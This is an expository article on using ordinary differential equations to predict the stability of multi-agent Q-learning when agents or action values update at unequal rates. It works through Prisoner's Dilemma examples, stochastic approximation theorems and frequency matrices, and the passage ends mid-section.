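# Predicting the stability of multi-agent AI training with differential equations when agents update at different rates

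## Independent learners and the ways their updates can be uneven

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn at the same time by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Its reward also depends on what the other agents do. Examples include pricing programs that compete in one market and robots that work as a team.

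In independent learning, the simplest method, each agent learns from its own actions and rewards and treats the other learners as part of its environment. A central learner that assigned a value to every combination of actions would soon have too many to handle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which have 9,765,625 joint actions. Independent learning has no general guarantee of convergence, but it often works. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an independent version of PPO, a common method for training neural-network policies, is a strong baseline in some cooperative tasks after modest tuning.

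Random, step-by-step updates make it hard to tell whether training will settle. Theorists therefore often replace them with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the speed and direction of change at every point. They usually choose the mean ODE, whose right-hand side is the learners' average update at each point. They can then use algebra to check whether the system returns to rest after a disturbance. But if the ODE leaves out how often each part of the system changes, the result applies to a different learner from the one being trained. The approximation can also fail because the real steps are too large, random noise builds up over a long run, or the agents learn from outdated data.

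### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Q-learning

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough for exact calculation and already hard enough to cause trouble. Two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, use these payoffs, with agent 1's reward first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
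|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns 3p on average and defection earns 1 + 4p. Defection therefore always earns 1 + p more. This makes mutual defection the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone. Both agents would still earn more if both cooperated.

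Q-learning is a standard algorithm for learning which actions pay. The agent keeps a number Q(a) for each action a, its running estimate of what that action is worth. In the single-state version nothing carries over from one round to the next except these numbers. After choosing a and receiving reward r, the agent makes one change:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

Here max Q is the larger of the agent's current values. The sum r + γ · max Q is the target, and the bracketed term is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The learning rate α, also called the step size, is the fraction of that gap that one update closes.

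The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. Some researchers set it to zero in games with one state. Goll and colleagues acknowledge that its use there is debatable but keep it, which fits a common reading of γ as the agent's estimate of the chance that the game continues for another round.

Suppose an agent has Q(C) = 2 and Q(D) = 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.8. It defects while the other agent cooperates, and it receives a reward of 5. The target is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4, which is 4.4 above the current estimate of Q(D). Q(D) therefore rises by one tenth of this difference, 0.44, to 3.44. Q(C) stays at 2 because the agent did not cooperate in that round and has no new reward from which to revise that estimate.

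### How the values become actions

Two rules for turning values into choices recur in this field. The Boltzmann rule gives each action a probability in proportion to exp(Q(a)/T). The parameter T, the temperature, controls how strongly the agent favours the higher value: a high temperature makes the choices nearly even, and a low one makes the agent pick the best-looking action almost every time. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

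P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp[(Q(D) − Q(C))/T])

At a temperature of 1, the update lowers the example agent's probability of cooperating from 0.27 to 0.19. The agent's estimate of the value of cooperation has not changed, but it will now test that estimate less often.

Under the cruder epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and chooses at random from all actions, including that one, with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the higher-valued action 95% of the time, however close the two values are.

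Boltzmann probabilities change smoothly with the values, but they have no fixed minimum above zero. When one value exceeds the other by 5 at a temperature of 1, the agent chooses the action with the lower value about once for every 148 times it chooses the other. Epsilon-greedy keeps each action's probability at or above ε/2 in a two-action game, but the probabilities jump when the values cross, which makes the right-hand side of the ODE discontinuous.

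### The moving target

When several agents learn at once, what each one is trying to estimate changes as the others learn, whereas a lone learner in an unchanging environment has a fixed target. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but not once the opponent learns to play something else. Researchers call this the moving target problem, or non-stationarity.

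Defection is always the best action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its value depends on how often the opponent cooperates. Suppose that agent 2 always defects. Agent 1 then earns 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. With a discount factor of 0.8, earning 1 in every later round adds 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 to the value of both actions, so agent 1's values should settle at 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection. At a temperature of 1, those values make agent 1 cooperate about 27% of the time. Agent 2's values are much higher against an opponent who cooperates that often, and Goll and colleagues put its targets at about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection.

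Both targets are thus more than 5 points higher, but the difference between them has grown only from 1 to about 1.3. Since the Boltzmann rule depends only on this difference, an agent that kept both values up to date would barely change its behaviour. But if it updates one value more often than the other, its estimate of the difference will be badly wrong for a while.

### Fixed points, eigenvalues and limit cycles

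The vocabulary of stability is easiest to learn on a system of two equations. Let x and y be the distances of two estimates from their resting values, and let them change as follows:

dx/dt = x − 3y

dy/dt = 2x − 2y

Both rates are zero only at x = y = 0, so this is the fixed point, a state the dynamics leave unchanged. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

The system's eigenvalues determine whether it comes to rest. They are the numbers λ for which the system has a pattern of motion that grows or shrinks like exp(λt). For these equations they solve λ² + λ + 4 = 0, which gives λ = −0.5 ± 1.94i. The negative real part means that disturbances shrink, and the imaginary part means that they also rotate, so the system spirals in to rest.

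If y changes at a quarter of its former speed, then dy/dt = 0.5x − 0.5y. The fixed point is still at zero, because scaling dy/dt doesn't change where it equals zero. But the eigenvalues become 0.25 ± 0.97i, and their positive real part means the system spirals outward. This happens because x grows on its own and only y brings it back, but y now responds too late to keep the oscillations from growing.

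At exactly half speed the real part is zero, and the system circles forever on a closed loop whose size depends on where it started. A limit cycle is an isolated loop, which these loops are not, and a stable limit cycle draws in nearby trajectories. No linear system has a limit cycle, but the University of Warwick lecture notes *Nonlinear oscillations* give a simple nonlinear system that does. A point turns around the origin at constant speed while its distance r from the origin obeys dr/dt = r(K − r²). For K = 0.25, the distance grows when it is below 0.5 and shrinks when it is above, so every trajectory that starts away from the origin approaches the circle of radius 0.5. For negative K, the origin is stable and there is no cycle. As K rises through zero, the origin loses its stability and a small stable cycle appears around it. This change is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation.

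Learning equations are nonlinear, but theorists can usually determine whether a fixed point is stable by computing the eigenvalues of a linear approximation near it. They cannot use these eigenvalues to predict where a trajectory goes after it leaves the neighbourhood of the fixed point.

### Actions, clocks and learning rates

Slowing y in the example stands for something that happens in real training in several ways.

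The most common kind of unevenness comes from Q-learning itself. An agent updates only the action it chose, so it updates each action as often as it chooses it. Goll and colleagues therefore write the average change in Q(a) as the learning rate times the probability of a times the average gap between target and estimate. In the earlier example, an agent's values settled at 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection against a constant defector. If the opponent begins to cooperate 27% of the time, equal update frequencies would initially make Q(D) rise about 1.3 times as fast as Q(C). With the agent's actual frequencies, 73% for defection and 27% for cooperation, Q(D) initially rises about 3.6 times as fast. The widening difference makes the agent defect more, so it updates Q(C) even less often. This unevenness changes with the policy and is not set by a designer.

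Whole agents can also update at different times. Two firms may reprice at different hours, or one may have the computing power to update more often. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, model this with Poisson clocks, which ring at random moments with a constant average frequency. When a firm's clock rings, that firm updates, and the other firm also updates with probability q. At q = 0 the firms update independently, and at q = 1 they always update together.

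Much earlier theory avoided uneven updates. In one family of algorithms, agents agree on when they may change their policies and keep them fixed in between, so that each agent's environment is stationary while it learns. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) argue in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* that agents in many decentralised applications cannot coordinate in this way, and prove a convergence result for one class of games that does not require it.

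Finally, two learning processes can have different learning rates. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two-timescale learning, in which designers deliberately give one player a much smaller step size than the other because this helps with convergence proofs. Rates can also differ within a single agent. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe actor-critic methods as running two processes in parallel, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are, and each can have its own rate.

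Two systems whose agents update unevenly in different ways can have the same mean ODE but behave differently over a long run. For example, an agent that updates half as often as its opponent has the same average speed as one that updates every time with half the learning rate, but it takes fewer, larger steps. If each update carries the same independent noise, the agent that updates less often accumulates twice as much variance. It also acts on an older policy between updates.

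The term "asynchronous" can also be confusing, because the literature uses it in two senses. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, call updating "asynchronous" when an algorithm revises only the value of the price it chose. Their "synchronous" algorithm revises the values of all prices in every period, using estimates of the profit each would have earned. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) and *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) use the words in the same way. Conjeaud and colleagues use "asynchronous" to mean that the agents update at different times. They note the conflict and consider their own usage better.

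They have a point, since "asynchronous" suggests clocks. But the two properties are independent. The firms in their model are asynchronous in the sense of Asker and colleagues even at q = 1, because each still revises only the value of the price it chose. A result about "asynchronous learning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property the researchers varied. The terms "per-action update frequency" and "separate clocks" are clumsier, but they make the distinction clear.

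### Three tests of an ODE

An ODE can be right about one feature of training and wrong about another, so "does it work?" is too coarse a question.

The easiest test for the ODE to pass is whether it has the right resting points. If every value receives some updates, multiplying its rate of change by a positive frequency cannot remove or create a zero. The origin remained a resting point when y slowed down, and Goll and colleagues find the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where models with and without update frequencies share a single fixed policy.

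Predicting the stability of those points correctly is a harder test for the ODE. Unequal speeds can change the eigenvalues without moving the fixed point, as the example with x and y showed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ODE that assumes equal frequencies predicts that the shared fixed policy is stable at settings where the actual learners cycle, and checking only the location of the equilibrium would not reveal the error.

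The remaining test is whether the ODE holds for as long as training runs. Goll and colleagues show one run in which two agents appear to have settled on cooperation, then abandon it after about two million steps. Training stopped at one million steps would have been reported as converged. This behaviour can come from drift too slow to notice, which a correct mean ODE will show if it is solved over a long enough period. It can also come from random updates that happen to add up and carry the agents out of a state that is stable on average, which no mean ODE can show, however accurate its frequencies are.

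## What theorems say when all updates are equally frequent

The mean ODE is easiest to justify when every estimate changes at every step, as in the pricing algorithm that Asker and colleagues call synchronous. Mathematicians have studied such updates since the 1950s and know fairly precisely when the random process follows its ODE and for how long.

### From random updates to an ODE

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defects, and its opponent cooperates at random half the time. The agent receives 5 or 1 with equal probability. With the discount factor set to zero, to keep the arithmetic short, its estimate Q of the value of defection changes by

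Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The average reward is 3, so the average of the bracket is 3 − Q. What remains, r − 3, is noise: it equals +2 or −2 and averages zero whatever happened before. The same split works for any number of learners:

X(n+1) = X(n) + α [ h(X(n)) + M(n+1) ]

Here X(n) lists all the estimates after n updates, h is the average update and M is the noise.

Over k updates, with k small enough that X barely moves, the average parts add up to αk·h(X). The noise terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of k. Suppose Q = 1, which makes the average bracket 2. At a learning rate of 0.001, the average part raises Q by about 0.2 in 100 updates, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. At a rate of 0.00001, the same rise takes 10,000 updates, but the total noise has a standard deviation of only 0.002.

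Smaller steps therefore give a cleaner path, only more slowly. To cancel the slowness, theorists speed up the clock and measure time as t = αn. As α approaches zero, the movement per unit of time stays at h(x) and the noise disappears, which leaves the mean ODE:

dx/dt = h(x)

In the example, this is dQ/dt = 3 − Q, so Q closes about 63% of the remaining gap to 3 in each unit of time.

Robbins and Monro started the subject in 1951 with a method for finding the zero of a function from noisy measurements. Ljung introduced the analysis by ODE in 1977, and Kushner and Clark developed it in a book the following year. These researchers mostly wanted algorithms that find a particular point, such as the minimum of a loss function, and the ODEs they had in mind run downhill to it. In the 1990s Benaïm, partly with Hirsch, extended the analysis to general ODEs, including those whose solutions cycle.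 Benaïm's *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999) is the standard account. This extension matters for games because two learners with different rewards usually have no common loss function to minimize.

### Learning rates that shrink

An agent can remove the noise entirely by lowering its learning rate during training. The usual conditions are that the rates sum to infinity and their squares sum to a finite number.

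The condition on the sum lets the estimates move as far as they need to. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on violate it, and on average they close only half of the initial gap, however long training runs. The condition on the squares keeps the accumulated variance finite, and a constant rate violates it. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions and make Q the plain average of all rewards so far.

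If the estimates stay bounded under such rates, they follow the ODE more and more closely. By Benaïm's limit set theorem, the set of states they keep approaching is then internally chain-transitive with probability one. *Selection principles for quasi-stationary distributions and reinforcement processes* (2026) defines this as a compact, connected, invariant set with no proper attractor. Invariant means that any solution of the ODE that starts in the set stays there forever, both forwards and backwards in time. A proper attractor is a smaller part of the set that draws in all nearby trajectories in the set.

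*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) uses an equivalent definition that is closer to what a noisy learner does. It must be possible to get from any point of the set to any other by following the ODE for a long time, making a tiny jump, following the ODE again, and so on. This must hold however long the stretches have to be and however tiny the jumps. The jumps represent the remaining noise.

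The rotating system from the Warwick lecture notes, with dr/dt = r(0.25 − r²), illustrates the definition. The circle of radius 0.5 qualifies because the motion carries each of its points to every other. The origin also qualifies because it is a resting point. The full disc inside the circle is invariant but doesn't qualify, because the circle attracts everything in it except the origin. A learner with this mean ODE must therefore settle at the origin or cycle. Since the origin is unstable, noise that pushes in every direction will drive the learner away from it, so the learner must cycle.

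*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that reinforcement processes "can and do follow limit cycles" when they lack a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory. Shrinking the learning rate removes noise, but it can't stop a cycle in the mean ODE.

The theorem is much less informative about the linear system that circled forever at exactly half speed. Each of its closed loops is internally chain-transitive, and so is any region filled with such loops, since tiny jumps can carry a state from one loop to the next. The learner could therefore end up on one loop or wander among many.

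The theorem identifies the possible long-run outcomes, but a training run may stop long before it gets near one. With learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first million updates cover about 14.4 units of ODE time, and covering 100 units would take about 10⁴³ updates.

### Keeping the estimates bounded

The limit set theorem requires the estimates to stay bounded. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) explicitly limits the result to runs where they do. Proving that the estimates stay bounded can be the hardest part, because unlucky noise might push them so far out that they never return.

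Borkar and Meyn (2000) proved, in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, that the estimates stay bounded with probability one if the origin is asymptotically stable for a simplified ODE. This condition is often easy to check. The simplified ODE replaces the average update h(x) with the limit of h(rx)/r as r grows, which describes the average update when the estimates are very large. In the example, h(rx)/r becomes 3/r − Q, which tends to −Q, so the reward drops out and only the pull towards zero is left.

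The proof also requires h to be Lipschitz, meaning that moving x changes h by at most a constant K times the distance moved. The noise must average zero given the past, and its variance must grow no faster than the square of the estimates. Under these conditions, if the full ODE has a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory, the estimates converge to it.

Q-learning with a discount factor meets the stability condition when the agent updates every value in every round. The rewards again drop out of the simplified ODE, which for each action is γ · max Q − Q(a). With γ = 0.8 and two equal, very large values, each falls by 20% of its size per unit of time. The discount factor prevents the values from growing without bound, whatever the game's payoffs.

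Borkar and Meyn's noise condition rules out Markovian noise, which is common in reinforcement learning. An environment often has a state that persists from one step to the next, such as a robot's position or last period's prices. If the state is unfavourable now, it will probably be unfavourable at the next step too, so the errors come in runs and no longer average zero given the past.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) extends the theorem to this case. The extension assumes a unique stationary distribution, meaning fixed long-run proportions of time spent in each state, and defines h as the average update under that distribution. The learning rates must shrink smoothly, as B/(n + c)^β does for 0.5 < β ≤ 1. A law-of-large-numbers condition ensures that errors average out fast enough for those rates. Solutions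 of the simplified ODE must again return to the origin from every starting point. Under these conditions, the estimates stay bounded with probability one.

An earlier extension by Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar required the updates to satisfy a stability condition for almost every value of the noise. Liu and colleagues require this only on average, so an update may push the estimates outward in one state if it pulls them back strongly enough in others.

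The result has two limitations. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to a bounded invariant set, and the full disc in the Warwick example is such a set, so their conclusion rules out less than chain transitivity does. More seriously, the stationary distribution in their theorem does not depend on the estimates. That suits a learner whose data come from a fixed policy, but independent learners change their policies as they learn, which changes the states they visit.

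### A constant learning rate

The Q-learners described so far keep α fixed, so the noise never disappears. Kurtz (1970) proved the relevant guarantee in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, with models from biology, epidemics, physics and chemistry in mind. Economists have since applied it to pricing algorithms.

Kurtz considered processes that make about N jumps per unit of time, each with size proportional to 1/N, so N corresponds to 1/α. *Fundamental Results on Fluid Approximations of Stochastic Process Algebra Models* (2010) gives the theorem in full. If the average movement is Lipschitz and the starting points agree in the limit, the largest distance between the random path and the ODE solution up to any fixed time t goes to zero as N grows.

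One first fixes the span of time and then chooses a learning rate small enough for it, so the theorem doesn't cover unlimited time at a given learning rate.

Because t = αn, 100 time units correspond to 10,000 updates at a rate of 0.01 and 100,000 at a rate of 0.001. A run of two million updates at a rate of 0.01 covers 20,000 units, so we can infer very little about it from an ODE solution that matches the first 100 units.

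Darling and Norris (2008), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, put numbers on the guarantee. To keep the path within ε of the ODE up to time t₀, they require the initial error and the accumulated noise each to stay below

δ = ε · exp(−K t₀) / 3

where K is the Lipschitz constant. Their basic bound on the chance of failure is proportional to the learning rate and to t₀/δ². For K = 1, keeping that bound the same while lengthening the span from 1 unit to 10 means cutting the learning rate by a factor of about 650 million.

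Such rates are impractical for training and usually unnecessary. The exponential factor allows for the worst case, in which the ODE magnifies every small error, as it does near an unstable point. Near a stable point, errors shrink, and the approximation is far better than the bound guarantees. The bound is most realistic where trajectories that start close together end up in different places.

How much noise remains near a stable point is easy to calculate for a linear update, and Borkar and Meyn use nearly the same example. Let e be the distance from the target, let each update close a fraction α of it, and let independent noise of variance σ² enter each time:

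e ← (1 − α) e + α W

The variance v of e stops changing when v = (1 − α)² v + α² σ², which gives

v = α σ² / (2 − α)

With σ = 1 and α = 0.01, the variance is about 0.005 and the standard deviation about 0.07. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example σ is 2, so Q keeps fluctuating around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Cutting the rate to 0.001 reduces this to about 0.045 but slows learning. The agent then needs about 4,600 updates to remove 99% of its initial error, compared with about 460 at 0.01. Borkar and Meyn conclude that the rate should be neither too small nor too large.

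A long-run result also holds for constant rates. If one equilibrium of the ODE attracts every trajectory and the rate α is small enough, the probability that the learners are more than a given distance from it at any one late moment is at most proportional to α. But this bound applies to each moment separately. Over an unlimited run, even very unlikely excursions will eventually happen, and if the ODE has a second stable state, one of them may move the learners there permanently or for a very long time.

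The deterministic limit also loses the variance, the tails and any bimodality across runs, as *Strong approximation of density dependent Markov chains on bounded domains* (2017) points out. If half of all training runs end in cooperation and half in defection, a single ODE solution will show at most one of these outcomes.

### Several learners in a game with states

Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, proves a theorem for several agents that learn at constant rates in a changing environment and influence the data they learn from. The theorems discussed so far do not quite fit this case. In a Markov game, the agents' joint action determines both their rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

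Kerzreho divides every update by N and runs N times as many rounds. The estimates then move slowly while the game keeps its normal pace. By the time the estimates have changed noticeably, the game has passed through its states so often that only the long-run proportions matter. The limit is the ODE

dx/dt = Σ μₓ(g) f(x, g)

in which g is one round of play (the state, the joint action and the next state), f is the update it causes, and μₓ is the long-run proportion of such rounds when the estimates are frozen at x. Unlike in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, these proportions may depend on x.

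The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The update is Lipschitz in the estimates, and the estimates stay in a bounded region.
- The policies are Lipschitz in the estimates, so a small change in values makes only a small change in behaviour.
- The game forgets where it started, at a minimum speed that is the same for all estimates in the region.

Q-learners that use the Boltzmann rule and also explore uniformly at random at a small rate satisfy these conditions in games where every state can follow every other. Their values stay in a bounded region. For example, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, an agent whose values start at or below 25 can never have a target above 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25. The random exploration keeps every action possible, and Kerzreho uses this to show that the influence of the game's past states fades over time.

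Under these assumptions, the learning process converges in distribution to the ODE over any finite time span. Kerzreho's bound on the expected distance shrinks like N^(−1/5), so reducing the bound tenfold requires learning rates 100,000 times smaller. In the linear example, making them 100 times smaller is enough. The slow rate comes from the proof, which divides the run into blocks and treats the estimates as constant within each. The blocks must be long enough for the game to average out but short enough to limit how far the estimates drift. The true error is probably smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show this.

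The same N divides every agent's update, so the limit does not depend on the overall learning rate, but the ratio between two agents' rates remains in f. Kerzreho sees this independence as both an advantage and a drawback, because the learning rate often matters early in training. Kerzreho also expects the approximation to last longer when the ODE has attractors for the learners to stay near, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

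When a Q-learner does not take an action, the update f for that action's value is zero. Kerzreho's average includes these zeros, so the ODE that the theorem justifies already contains each action's update frequency. The frequency matrix is a way of writing these frequencies separately.

### When the policy jumps

Epsilon-greedy agents violate the assumption about policies because their choice probabilities jump when two values cross. The average update jumps at the same point, and an ODE with a jump may have no solution.

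Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate this with a number θ whose rate of change is −1 when θ is above zero and +1 when it is zero or below. A learner with these updates and shrinking steps converges to zero, but the ODE has no solution that starts there. θ cannot stay at zero, because its rate of change there is +1, and it cannot move up, because its rate of change just above zero is −1.

Filippov's remedy is to allow a range of velocities at the jump. At zero, θ may move at any velocity between −1 and +1, including 0, so staying there becomes a solution. A rule that gives a set of permitted velocities at each point, instead of a single one, is called a differential inclusion. Away from the jump, the set has one member, and the inclusion is an ODE.

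The intermediate speeds describe an agent that keeps switching between two policies. Suppose x is the value of cooperation minus that of defection, and y is some other estimate. Let the average velocity of (x, y) be (1, 2) when x is negative and (−3, 0) when it is positive. Then x moves toward zero from either side, so the agent keeps crossing x = 0. To stay near zero, it must make three quarters of its updates on the negative side, because ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0. Meanwhile y moves at ¾ × 2 = 1.5, a speed that neither policy produces alone. With ε = 0.1, the agent cooperates in 27.5% of rounds, although its probability of cooperating in any one round is either 5% or 95%. This motion is called sliding, a name that *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) traces to mechanical models with friction.

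Most of the theory still holds for differential inclusions. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin extended the limit set theorem to them in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (2005), with applications to learning in games. *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (2015) extended the boundedness condition. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) reports that this condition was far easier to establish for epsilon-greedy agents than for agents using a modified Boltzmann rule.

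Gopalan and Thoppe used this theory to explain odd behaviour in a single agent. Their environment had two states and two actions, and the agent represented its values with a two-parameter linear formula that could express the correct values exactly. They trained it three times from the same starting point near the best policy. One run ended at the best policy, one ended at a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies. The inclusion has an attractor for each outcome, and the switching run corresponds to a sliding point on the border between two policies. In another environment, the only attractor belonged to the worst of the four policies.

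An agent that keeps a separate value for every state and action does not have this problem. Gopalan and Thoppe show that solutions of its differential inclusion can converge only to the correct values. But their proof covers a single agent in an unchanging environment, and the guarantee no longer applies when other agents are also learning, because the target then moves.

Jumps can also make the ODE fail the easiest of the three tests, whether it has the right resting points. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) gives an example in which an epsilon-greedy learner with a linear formula has no solution, one solution or several, depending on ε. In another example, raising ε creates a solution with the best policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

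A differential inclusion predicts less than an ODE where motion on both sides of a discontinuity is away from it. For example, if θ moves at +1 above zero and −1 below, a solution starting at zero can go up or down immediately, or stay at zero for any length of time first. A Boltzmann rule avoids this ambiguity, but its action probabilities can change sharply with the difference in action values. With two actions, the steepest slope is 1/(4T), so lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.01 raises it from 0.25 to 25. The policy remains Lipschitz, so the theorems still apply, but the Lipschitz constant K can become so large that the explicit error bounds are useless after a short time.

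For constant learning rates, Roth and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*, prove that the random path stays close to some solution of the inclusion over any finite time span, with high probability. In the long run, as the rate goes to zero, the process spends almost all its time near the Birkhoff centre, roughly the states to which solutions keep returning. These include resting points and cycles. If there are several of these, the result does not determine how the learners divide their time among them or how long they stay at one before moving to another.

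## What theorems say when updates are uneven

In each round, a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken. Mathematicians call such a process asynchronous stochastic approximation. It also has a mean ODE, but each component has an extra factor that reflects how often the corresponding value is updated.

### The frequency matrix

Suppose the learners update component i of their estimates in a fraction pᵢ of all rounds. Each update moves it by α·hᵢ(x) on average, so its average movement per round is α·pᵢ·hᵢ(x). With these fractions on the diagonal of a matrix P and zeros everywhere else, the mean ODE becomes

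dx/dt = P h(x)

P is the frequency matrix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the entry for an agent's Q(C) is its probability of cooperating. If the agent has its own clock and can update in only half of all rounds, the entry is half that probability. In a game with states, the entry is also multiplied by the share of time the game spends in the relevant state.

Borkar (1998), in *Asynchronous stochastic approximations*, analysed distributed algorithms through an ODE of this kind. Perkins and Leslie (2011), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions*, note that its long-run behaviour is harder to study because the matrix in it can change over time and is not known exactly in advance. If the update frequencies are fixed, however, linear algebra is enough to study it.

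### Same resting points, different stability

Uneven updates do not move the resting points if every component's update frequency is positive. Near a resting point, small displacements follow the linear system with matrix PJ. J is the Jacobian of h, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in component i's average update per unit change in component j. P multiplies each row of J by the corresponding component's update frequency, which can change the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts.

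Consider two learners with one parameter each, x for learner 1 and y for learner 2:

dx/dt = x − 4y

dy/dt = 2x − 3y

The rows of J are (1, −4) and (2, −3). A two-by-two system is stable exactly when its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is negative and its determinant is positive. If learner 1 updates f times as often as learner 2, the trace is f − 3 and the determinant is 5f, so the system is stable as long as f is below 3.

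| Updates by learner 1 for each update by learner 2 | Eigenvalues | Motion near the resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 ± 2i | spirals in |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 3.12i | spirals in, more slowly |
| 3 | ± 3.87i | circles |
| 4 | 0.5 ± 4.44i | spirals out |

In systems of any size, the loss of stability begins with an oscillation. The determinant of PJ equals the determinant of J times the product of the frequencies. If it is initially nonzero, changing the frequencies cannot make it zero, so no eigenvalue can pass through zero. A stable point can therefore become unstable only when a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis.

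The type of resting point matters. The equations above arise when each learner follows the gradient of its own reward, with rewards x²/2 − 4xy for learner 1 and 2xy − 3y²/2 for learner 2. With y held at zero, learner 1's reward is x²/2, which is lowest at the resting point, so learner 1 would gain by moving in either direction. Only learner 2's response brings it back.

Each diagonal entry of J is the curvature of one learner's reward when only that learner moves. If both entries are negative, say −a and −b, each learner is at a strict local maximum of its own reward. The trace of PJ is then −(fa + b), which is negative for every f, and its determinant has the same sign as that of J. So if two such one-parameter learners are stable at equal rates, they are stable at all rates.

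This protection doesn't extend to three learners. Let J have the rows (−1, 2, −4), (2, −1, −4) and (1, 1, −3), so all three own-curvatures are negative. The difference between the first two estimates shrinks at rate 3. Their average u and the third estimate z obey du/dt = u − 4z and dz/dt = 2u − 3z, the same equations as in the unstable example. If learners 1 and 2 both update more than three times as often as learner 3, the system spirals outward. Neither of them can gain by moving alone, but they reinforce each other's movements, and learner 3 has to counteract their joint movement.

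Two Q-learners with two actions each have four estimates in total, so the two-parameter result does not apply to them either. An ODE that assumes equal update frequencies can therefore wrongly predict a stable policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Games that uneven updating cannot destabilise

Some systems stay stable whatever the frequencies are, provided they are positive.

The simplest case is a team whose members all climb the same reward function V. Each parameter moves at pᵢ times the slope of V in its direction, so V changes at the rate Σ pᵢ(∂V/∂xᵢ)². This rate is positive everywhere except at resting points, where it is zero, so uneven update frequencies can change the path uphill but cannot make it loop, even if the frequencies vary during training. Near a strict local maximum, J is usually symmetric and negative definite, meaning that xᵀJx is negative for every nonzero x.

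Even if J is not symmetric, the system is stable at any update frequencies when xᵀJx is negative for every nonzero x. The weights 1/pᵢ in the sum of squares Σ xᵢ²/pᵢ cancel the frequencies, so the sum changes at the rate 2xᵀJx and shrinks whenever x is nonzero. Many zero-sum games meet this condition. In these games, the learners' effects on each other are equal and opposite, so they cancel out of xᵀJx and leave only the learners' own curvatures, which are negative. The example with the threshold of 3 fails the condition because xᵀJx equals 1 at (1, 0).

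The most important case for Q-learning is a maximum-norm contraction, in which each estimate moves toward a target, and changing the estimates by at most e changes every target by at most γe, with γ below 1. If the estimate furthest from its resting value is at distance e, its target is at most γe from that value, so any update moves the estimate closer on average. The largest error therefore shrinks, whichever estimates the learner updates most often.

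A single Q-learner with a discount factor γ in an unchanging environment has this property, which Tsitsiklis used in 1994 to prove that asynchronous Q-learning converges. Yongacoglu and colleagues state the result for an agent whose opponents have fixed policies. The agent's estimates converge with probability one to the correct values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers each learning rate suitably with the number of visits.

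When the opponents also learn, their values affect their policies, which affect the agent's targets, and the combined system may no longer be a contraction. A high enough temperature makes it a contraction again because policies then respond only weakly to values. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and γ = 0.8, any temperature above 10 is enough, but at those temperatures agents choose almost at random.

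### Learning rates based on each value's own count

An agent can cancel the frequency matrix by giving each value its own schedule of learning rates. Suppose the k-th update of each value has a rate of 1/k, and the agent has defected in 750 of 1,000 rounds. Its next update of Q(D) has a rate of about 1/750, and its next update of Q(C) has a rate of about 1/250. If it keeps defecting three quarters of the time, the average rates per round are 0.75/750 for Q(D) and 0.25/250 for Q(C). Both equal 0.001 because the agent takes proportionally smaller steps for the value it updates more often.

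Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. With d components, suitable learning rates and balanced updating, the limit is

dx/dt = (1/d) h(x)

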